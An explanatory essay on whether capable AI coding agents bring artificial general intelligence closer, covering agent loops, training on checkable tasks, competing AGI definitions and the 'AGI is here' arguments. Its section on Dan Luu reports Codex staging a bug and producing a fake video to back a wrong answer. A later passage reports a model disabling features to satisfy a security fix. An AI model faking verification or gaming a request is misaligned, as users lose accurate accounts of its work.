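# Do capable AI coding agents bring artificial general intelligence closer, and how can such claims be tested?

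## What coding agents are and what is claimed about them

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to write, run and correct code until it finishes a task. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Since late 2025, coding agents have been able to work on software for hours with little help. Some people conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, already exists or is very near. Others reply that the agents are strong only where a computer can check the result.

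### One run of an agent

In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison defines agents this way: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any operation that the model can trigger in the software around it, such as opening a file or running a command. This software is called the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is a harness around Claude models. OpenAI's Codex is a harness for GPT models.

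Suppose an online shop charges the full price even when a customer enters a discount code, and one of the shop's automatic tests fails as a result. A developer types "fix the failing tests". The harness combines that sentence with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts such as the current folder, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. According to Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the model then returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here the first reply will probably be a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model.

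The name of the failing test appears in the error output. The model calls tools to search the code and then read the file that computes prices. On a bigger job it may write a plan first, and Codex includes a tool just for recording and updating that plan. Next the model edits the code and runs the tests again. Perhaps the discount now works but a test for gift cards has started to fail. The new error goes into the prompt and the model tries a different edit, repeating this process sometimes through hundreds of tool calls.

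The run stops when the model writes an ordinary message, such as one saying that all tests pass, instead of requesting a tool. Nothing in the loop guarantees that the message is true. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a basic run stops when Claude judges the task complete or needs more information from the user.

The model chooses each step but produces only text. The harness executes the commands, asks the user's permission where the settings require it, and in Claude Code saves a copy of each file before an edit so that the user can undo it. The model retains nothing between calls, as Willison points out in *How coding agents work*, so the harness has to resend the whole history each time. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the session can get lost this way.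 Willison estimates that a simple working agent takes only a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more.

### Training on checkable tasks

Coding agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can judge quickly and automatically, for example by running a program's tests. A model trained only on existing code is not yet good at this kind of work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely.

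*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes the scale of one such setup. In each training round, the model made 64 attempts at each of 16 software problems, or 1,024 attempts in all. The training system ran every proposed fix and scored it using the compiler and the tests, without human graders.

GRPO, a common training method covered in the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), compares the scores of a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, with a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each failing one gets about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts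 like those that passed and less likely to produce ones like those that failed. If all 64 pass, or all 64 fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need a great many tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not others.

Software offers many tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Public code repositories are full of old bug reports, each with the change that fixed it and often with tests. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model of that name, describes more than 10,000 checkable environments that its developers built from such records, across thousands of repositories and nine programming languages. Failed attempts also do little harm, since the trainers can throw away a broken copy of a program and start again. Legal strategies and hiring decisions lack these advantages, since their results may take years to show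 and people then argue about them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, reports that Jeremy Kahn of Fortune magazine argued in February 2026 that automated testing makes coding easier to automate than other office work. Automatic checks can be extended to some of that other work, though. GLM-5's developers also trained their model to make presentation slides, using software that scored the layout.

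Tests are an imperfect training signal even for code, because training rewards any program that passes, including a wrong one. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on building such training tasks, cites earlier work in which larger test suites exposed wrong programs that the original tests had let through. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one remedy, in which other AI models check beforehand that the tests enforce the behaviour the task requires. Pass or fail is also a crude grade. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, note that it gives good and bad debugging the same credit when both end in the same result. They had the model compare its own attempts and used its preferences as a small extra reward, which improved results on two standard sets of software problems.

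### From February 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Code on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described it as a "limited research preview" and reported that early testers had seen it finish, in one pass, tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex that April. Willison tried Claude Code in this period but did not adopt it for daily work, because he had to correct it too often for it to save time.

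That changed in November 2025, which Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) describes as the first of three turning points. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November (TechTalks, *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025). Willison found that Claude Code usually produced the right result when it ran Opus 4.5. The Claude Code harness was already nine months old, so the improvement probably came mostly from the new model.

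Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had on the two-hour take-home exam the company gives applicants to its performance engineering team. However, the model made several attempts, and a selection procedure chose among them. The exam also does not test collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years, as Anthropic noted.

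*November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes Willison's view that the models had improved by a small step that "tips across an invisible capability line". This seems right. If an agent is right six times in ten, checking its work can take as much time as it saves, but if it is right nine times in ten, it may be worth using all day. Programmers can therefore change their habits within a month even if agents keep improving at the same pace as before, so a sudden change in habits is poor evidence of a leap in ability.

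By February 2026 news of coding agents had spread well beyond programmers. Nolan reports that Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a viral essay about agents that build and test whole applications while the developer walks away. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University and long-standing critic of the AI field, called the essay "weaponized hype" and noted that Shumer had no data to show that AI can write complex applications without errors.

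Willison's second turning point is the arrival of what he calls Fable-class models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. US export controls took it off the market three days later, and it returned on 1 July. Willison's test for the class is whether a model can reach a goal by brute force when the user only defines the goal and provides the right tools. He later gave two such models five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres. At the launch, Anthropic relayed a much larger example from the payments company Stripe, which said Fable 5 had made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The example is concrete, but a customer's success story in a launch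 announcement is a best case.

The third turning point, in September and October 2026, is the most interesting for the question of AGI because it concerns something no test suite measures. Models became good at three-dimensional modelling and then at making games. In a September talk, Willison had reassured the audience that only humans could yet design a game people enjoy. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 that his strategy game was not fun enough. The model spent 12 hours play-testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. This is only his opinion of his own game, but he also saw games at two conferences that season that he thought were worth playing.

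In November 2026 the leading coding models are Claude Fable 5.2, released on the 9th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) announced for GitHub's coding assistant on the 17th. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before the release, the new models helped engineers with software migrations that had been infeasible before. It also reports that they formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means they rewrote the long proof so that a computer can check every step. Willison has not decided whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth turning point, but he says it can build any software he can imagine and clearly describe.

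### A user who got both gains and fabrications

Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case in which Codex faked evidence for its answer. Around the middle of 2025, Luu asked Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a certain bug. The first answer fell outside the dates Luu had given, and the next one or two were obviously wrong. Codex then gave a plausible answer and reported that it had written a test that confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and Codex produced one that showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Codex had staged the bug in an artificial browser environment, which Luu discovered only by trying to reproduce the problem by hand.

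The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu counts the episode as "still a huge time saver". Luu went on to use agents heavily. One of the resulting systems turns a customer's complaint into a proposed fix, and human reviewers have so far found no clear false alarms among the fixes. Luu's background helps explain the good results. He spent a decade at a chip company where about a thousand machines generated and ran tests around the clock, and he has agents work in the same style.

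Luu's fake video came from a 2025 model, but later models can still follow the letter of a request and miss its purpose. In October 2026, Willison (2026) relayed a team's account of having GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review. Everything stopped working because Astra had secured the insecure features by switching them off. The same team credited Fable 5 with making its very hands-off way of working possible, so its experience within one year provides evidence for both camps.

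### Three claims about AGI

People who cite these agents as a sign of AGI may be making any of three claims. The arrival claim is that AGI is already here. The trend claim is that measured progress, such as the growing length of the tasks agents can finish, shows that AGI is near. The feedback claim is that coding agents will speed up the research that leads to AGI. OpenAI encouraged the feedback claim in February 2026 when it described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

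The arrival claim is about how to classify existing systems, while the other two bear on timelines. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045. Forecasters often quote only the median, here 2032, but two people with the same median can disagree sharply about the next two years. A timeline gets shorter when probability moves to earlier dates.

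Each claim can be true while the other two are false. For example, if AGI means doing ordinary desk work in most professions about as well as an average employee, and a 2026 model meets that standard, then the arrival claim is true. The trend claim would be false, because a curve cannot show that AGI is approaching if it has already arrived. The feedback claim would also be false if human researchers did the work that produced the model.

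In another scenario, only the trend claim is true. The definition of AGI is stricter, and no current system meets it. Capabilities rise steadily because companies keep buying more chips, and they meet the definition in 2029. The agents save engineers a lot of typing, but they don't speed up research because every experiment still has to wait for computing power.

The feedback claim could be true on its own. Suppose that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, that the impressive curves cover only tasks whose results can be checked, and that people working unaided would need another 40 years. If agents that run experiments well sped up this work, AGI might arrive 15 years sooner but still be 25 years away.

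## What the term AGI means and which meanings coding agents bear on

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without these, their claims are hard to check, because the best-known definitions differ in both what they measure and the threshold they set. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three of them and concludes that they are separate quantities, "not three estimates of one quantity".

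Two imagined systems help distinguish the definitions. The first, the specialist, does every software task perfectly but cannot learn a new office job, so after a year at an insurer's claims desk it would still handle claims as badly as on its first day. The second, the apprentice, starts out mediocre at everything, roughly like an adult with no relevant training, but after a month in any job it works as well as a typical experienced employee.

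### OpenAI's charter: economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ...". The humans could be average workers or the best in each field, and "most" work could be measured by jobs, hours or pay. It is also unclear whether physical work counts, although Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, took the closing of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include it.

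OpenAI has not stuck to one wording either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

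A clear strength of the charter's definition is that people already measure economic value. But Morris and colleagues point out that the law or public opinion might keep a system out of a job it could do, and economic figures would then not reflect that ability. They also doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity.

The specialist is not AGI by this standard, because software is only a small part of valuable work. Even if it programmed perfectly, it could not meet the standard by writing programs to do all the other jobs. To automate insurance claims, for example, it would need to know how people handle claims, which it cannot learn. Human experts would have to explain everything, so they would be supplying the ability it lacks.

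The apprentice is harder to classify. On its first day it outperforms nobody. A month later, copies of it can match typical employees in every office job, which still falls short of outperforming them. But if each copy costs a tenth of a salary and works at night, many employers would say it outperforms people. The charter doesn't specify whether cost and speed count.

### Levels of AGI: performance and generality

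Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, rate a system on two axes. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. There are five levels of performance for AI:

| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
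| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

From the Competent level up, an AI is compared with adults who have the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

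A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at simple coding and short essays but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them "Emerging AGI". They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for most older ideas of AGI, but place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI". Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

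Morris and colleagues did not write the list of tasks, and they declined to say what share of it a system must pass, beyond guessing that the share would be very high but below 100%. Their two-way split between narrow and general is another weakness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five grades of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, these grades depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied the tasks are. Grades seem better suited to coding agents, because one that also handles spreadsheets and slides is neither narrow nor general.

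Under this scheme, the specialist is a "Superhuman Narrow AI", in the same category as the chess program Stockfish. The apprentice begins as Emerging AGI and becomes Competent AGI once it has learned most jobs. The scheme also leaves open whether to count a job that the apprentice could learn but hasn't yet.

### A Definition of AGI: ten tested abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed it over a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together.

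From this map Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. They break every ability into smaller ones with sample tasks, which anyone can put to an AI and grade by hand. A score of 100% means AGI. Their results for two OpenAI models, in points out of 10 for each ability, were:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
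| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit does not solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
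| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The zero for memory storage comes from tasks such as summarizing the ending of a draft novel the user shared the day before. The score makes sense because language models retain nothing between calls.

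These scores are out of date, since GPT-5 is far behind the models of late 2026. But the project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a November paper, still used scores from the same table. The most recent comparable evidence uses a different scheme. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several newer systems, with two of Google's Gemini 3 models highest overall. Factual knowledge, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, and planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. These estimates can't be converted into points on the older scale, but they still show an uneven profile.

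Some points may also be much harder to gain than others. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article to the definition, separates gaps that ordinary engineering can close from those that need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or even a change of paradigm. So we can't simply extrapolate from the rise from 27 to 57 in two years to predict when the score will reach 100.

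Both imagined systems would fall short of 100%. The specialist would do well on reading and mathematics, but it would lose most or all of its points for memory storage because it cannot learn a new job. The apprentice would probably get full marks for memory storage and middling marks elsewhere. It could raise its total by studying calculus and history, though studying might not make it faster. The standard is high for people too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

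### Why an average and a minimum disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total "could be misleading". They give the case of a system that scores 90% overall and zero on memory storage, which would in effect have amnesia. Compare it with a steadier system, scoring each ability from 0 to 100:

| | Nine abilities | Memory storage | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | 100 each | 0 | 90 | 0 |
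| Even system | 60 each | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With the same test results and a pass mark of 50, the uneven system passes easily on its average score but fails completely on its minimum. It also ranks far ahead by average and last by minimum.

The two rules agree at a score of 100, because an average can reach 100 only if every ability does. At lower scores they can differ, so reading 57% as "more than halfway to AGI" or treating 90% as close enough is misleading.

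There are also rules in between. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness *p*. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and at minus infinity only the lowest score counts. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean (the limit at *p* = 0) of 30, a harmonic mean (*p* = −1) of 18, and a minimum of 10.

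Fourati applied this to GPT-5, starting from an ordinary average of 58 instead of the 57 in the current text of *A Definition of AGI*. The geometric mean came to 16 and the harmonic mean to 0. The 16 is unreliable because a geometric mean with a zero in it is always zero, and Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with one millionth. Using one ten-thousandth would have given about 25. The calculation still shows how much of GPT-5's apparent progress depends on letting strengths make up for weaknesses.

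Whether they can make up for weaknesses is the main point in dispute. Coding agents are a good test case, since their harnesses work around the missing memory by resending the history. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argued in 2025 that this one would fail on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated context. That now looks too pessimistic for tasks that take days. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra can work by itself for several days on jobs that span different occupations. However, the workaround still doesn't amount to learning, since the article also reports that the notations the model invents for itself are lost afterwards and don't build up from one task to the next.

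*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers come close to judging a system by its weakest faculty, because they hold that a system behind humans in even one cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They would report a profile of results across the faculties without a total score.

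An average can also hide failures within a single skill. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find trivial, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

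### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

All the definitions so far start from what a system can do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A fair comparison must also account for how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

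Chollet argues that with enough training data or hand-written rules, developers can get a system to any level of skill at a fixed task while leaving it unable to do another. People can mistake this skill for intelligence because a person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful elsewhere, whereas a chess program may have no such abilities. So no single task can prove intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn many new things.

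Chollet's definition gives sceptics a reply to the common complaint that they change their criteria whenever a machine meets them. By his definition, they were right not to count chess as evidence of intelligence, though they were wrong if they had ever promised to. But someone who wants a contract drafted doesn't care whether the drafter learned efficiently, and Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a fixed task done.

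Chollet argues that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. Even humans are specialized, since they are good at finding a short route through a handful of cities but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. He therefore rejects AGI as an absolute goal and proposes comparing machines with people over the range of things people do. For this purpose he designed ARC, a set of puzzles that rely only on knowledge close to what humans are born with.

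The specialist's perfect code counts for almost nothing here. The apprentice looks excellent, but a calendar month doesn't measure how much experience it had. It learns as efficiently as a person if it picks up claims handling from the same few hundred cases as a human trainee, but not if it needs ten thousand copies practising around the clock on millions of simulated claims.

### Legg and Hassabis: the typical person and the full human range

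Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, define AGI very differently. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg has long defined it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He now calls a system at about this level "Minimal AGI". Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, presumably including those of great physicists and novelists.

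Both definitions require breadth, so the specialist meets neither. The apprentice meets Legg's definition, because a typical person is also mediocre at most things and can learn a job. But the apprentice does not meet Hassabis's, because becoming an average employee in every office would not give it the abilities of an exceptional scientist.

Morris and colleagues note that Legg's wording doesn't specify which tasks and which people count. One way to specify both is to use the profiles that Burnell, Legg and colleagues propose, which would compare a system on ten faculties with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would fit the spirit of Minimal AGI. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would be nearer to what Hassabis means by AGI, though even a representative sample would include few geniuses.

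Most people would fail a test that required them to be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass, since (1/2)^10 is 1/1,024. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is larger, but it is still a minority.

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a stricter definition, which requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A looser definition, used to argue that AGI has already arrived, is simply the ability to figure things out.

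### What success at coding counts towards

The verdicts on the two imagined systems are:

| Definition | What it measures | Specialist | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Valuable work done better than people do it | No | No at first, arguable after a month |
| Morris and colleagues | Level reached on most cognitive tasks | No (Superhuman Narrow AI) | Emerging AGI, later Competent AGI |
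| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten tested abilities | No | No |
| Chollet | Efficiency of learning | Very low | High, if it needs no more practice than a person |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | What people can typically do | No | Yes |
| Hassabis | The full human range | No | No |

A system that could only code, even flawlessly, would not be AGI under any of these definitions. Real coding agents can do some other things too, and their success with code still counts toward AGI, though how much depends heavily on the definition.

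Coding ability counts most directly toward AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. Writing software is valuable work, and an agent that runs for hours without help is also evidence of the autonomy that the charter requires. But coding ability counts only in proportion to software's share of all valuable work, plus the share of other work that the new software automates.

Coding is one of many tasks in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, and AI had already reached their Competent level for simple programs in 2023. Raising coding alone to Superhuman would not change the overall rating. Some behaviour during a coding run matters more than the code, because the scheme requires metacognitive skills such as knowing one's limits. The run in which Codex gave Dan Luu a staged video as proof of a wrong answer would count as a failure of this skill, even though the next answer was correct.

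Coding is not one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score. It draws on reading, mathematics and reasoning, but GPT-5 already had 27 of the 30 points available for those. Planning, which long coding runs constantly require, counts for only one point out of 100. Agents could therefore become much better at software while their total score barely rises, because GPT-5's biggest gaps are in memory storage and speed.

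Under Chollet's definition, an agent's training matters as much as its results. If an agent has practised on thousands of software problems, fixing another bug in a popular programming language is little evidence of intelligence. Writing good programs in a newly invented language after reading only the manual would be strong evidence.

Minimal AGI doesn't require coding, because most people can't program. A coding agent's success is relevant to minimal AGI only as a sign of more ordinary abilities, such as following instructions and recovering from mistakes. Hassabis's definition requires expert programming, since some humans can do it, but also a very wide range of other abilities.

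Under any of the definitions, evaluators must decide whether to credit the model or the whole agent. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that this makes a model look more intelligent whenever someone improves the harness, even if the model itself hasn't changed. To address this, they would give the human participants the same tools. A fair comparison for a coding agent would then be a programmer with a search engine, a test suite and the same files.

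## The argument that AGI has already arrived

Many people who say that AGI is here have a loose definition in mind, and some of them admit it. In January 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told CNBC that AI had already passed the milestone "by some definitions". Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that her clearest example was coding, where Claude is now comparable to many of Anthropic's own engineers. She added that Claude cannot do many things that people can. AGI has so many definitions that AI almost certainly does meet some of them, but the coding example proves little, because chess programs also matched professionals in one field.

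Two essays from early 2026 make a bolder case. One is Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, which makes its money from start-ups, and the essay ends with business advice for founders. The firm says it has no authority to propose a technical definition of AGI and offers a "functional" one instead: the ability to figure things out.

The other, *AGI is Here*, appeared on the forum LessWrong about two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Its author, who writes code with the models every day, lists what he would probably, in 2018, have expected of AGI. It would think, make plans, achieve goals (including intermediate goals it set for itself) and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can".

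Together the essays give this argument:

1. AGI is the ability to figure things out, which means reaching a goal by trying something, noticing that it failed and trying something else.
2. Figuring things out takes knowledge, reasoning and iteration.
3. Coding agents have all three. Language models had broad knowledge by 2022 and learned to reason at length in late 2024, and around the start of 2026 agents such as Claude Code became good at iterating for hours.
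4. What the agents still cannot do is mostly the fault of the harness, and the model itself is capable enough.
5. People in 2018 would have called such a system AGI, so anyone who refuses the name now is moving the goalposts.

Steps 1 to 3 are Sequoia's, and steps 4 and 5 come from *AGI is Here* and its defenders.

### Whether the definition lets in too much

Sequoia's definition of AGI, "figuring things out", doesn't specify how well a system must do this or on which problems. A chess program that tries out plans and drops the bad ones could meet it, as could a satnav that finds a way round a closed road. Sequoia surely means a wide range of problems, but its definition doesn't include range, which is what "general" refers to in AGI. Sequoia also estimates that agents can work reliably for only about 30 minutes, and few people would say that a colleague with that limit can figure things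 out.

The list in *AGI is Here* includes range, but it relies heavily on the word "attempt". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could attempt almost any written task but did many of them badly. If the criterion were doing most tasks as well as an ordinary person, two weeks of coding with a new model could not show that the model meets it. One reader commented that the models' competence falls off steeply outside coding, the area where the author mostly uses them.

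Defenders can answer that the range of tasks a system can attempt is separate from how well it does them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023, before Claude Code existed. They wrote that earlier AI systems did only the tasks engineers had trained them for, whereas language models take on any task a user can describe. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, dated the arrival of AGI to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model that beat specialized models at a wide range of language tasks.

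According to this defence, the definition is broad and should be. If so, however, coding agents add nothing to the case that AGI has arrived, since it was here years before them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claim AI competence only at tasks with "quantifiable performance", which leaves out much office work.

### A single recruiting search

Sequoia's main evidence that agents can figure things out beyond code is one story. A founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations who is technical enough to impress senior engineers but happy to spend time on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn by job title, finds hundreds of profiles that don't show who is good at the job, and switches to YouTube recordings of conference talks. From more than 50 speakers, it keeps about a dozen with a real following on Twitter. Then it looks for people who have been posting less, which might mean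 they are losing interest in their jobs. That leaves three candidates, and the agent rules out two and drafts an email to the third, completing the search in 31 minutes.

If the story is accurate, the agent did iterate, changing its approach several times without instructions. But Sequoia doesn't name the founder or say how many searches went wrong, whether the woman answered the email, or whether she went on to do the job well. One success chosen by a firm that invests in such products can show that agents sometimes do this, but not how often. A fair test would give an agent and a human recruiter the same hundred vacancies and check a year later which hires had worked out.

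The recruiting agent also had less feedback than a coding agent, which gets an error message when it runs the tests after a bad edit. It could correct a useless search, but it had no way to learn in those 31 minutes that the candidate was posting less because she had a new baby, so it couldn't correct a wrong guess about her. One commenter on *AGI is Here* was fairly impressed by the new agents but named "navigating abstract domains with bad feedback loops" as something they still couldn't do.

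### The model or the harness

*AGI is Here* acknowledges that Claude cannot make a peanut butter sandwich but attributes this to the harness. It expresses confidence that the existing models could make one, given a few weeks and some advances in robotics.

Sometimes the harness is to blame for a low score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player must work out the rules and the aim without instructions. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model. A harness can also hurt performance by doing too much. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that several of the written procedures OpenAI had painstakingly built up for its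 models that year now make Astra perform worse.

But any failure can be blamed on the harness. The claim that a better harness would fix it is a prediction, and nobody knows whether it is true until someone builds that harness. Another commenter preferred to call AGI "latent", meaning that developers could build it around current models without fundamentally new technology. That view is coherent, but it implies that AGI has not arrived yet.

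Users sometimes do part of the harness's job. One reader could not get a model to extract and reformat sections of books, even with numbered instructions, and suspected that the supposed AGI was a model plus a patient LessWrong user. The author replied that he gives his agent several hundred lines of standing instructions and a few hundred more words for each job. New employees get handbooks too, so needing long instructions doesn't settle whether a system is AGI. A reasonable rule is to credit the system when one harness serves many kinds of task and leaves the hard decisions to the model. Astra's high score meets this standard because the harness only preserved the model's own reasoning. When an expert supplies a page of advice on how to do a particular job, part of the credit belongs to the expert.

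### The same standard for people and machines

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), all four from the University of California San Diego, also claim that AGI has already arrived, but for a different reason. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, they argue that we judge other people's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that language models have now given us more evidence of this kind than we ask of a person.

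Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a 2025 Turing test judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which Chen and colleagues don't require because so few people achieve it. A later result may belong in that tier. AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it.

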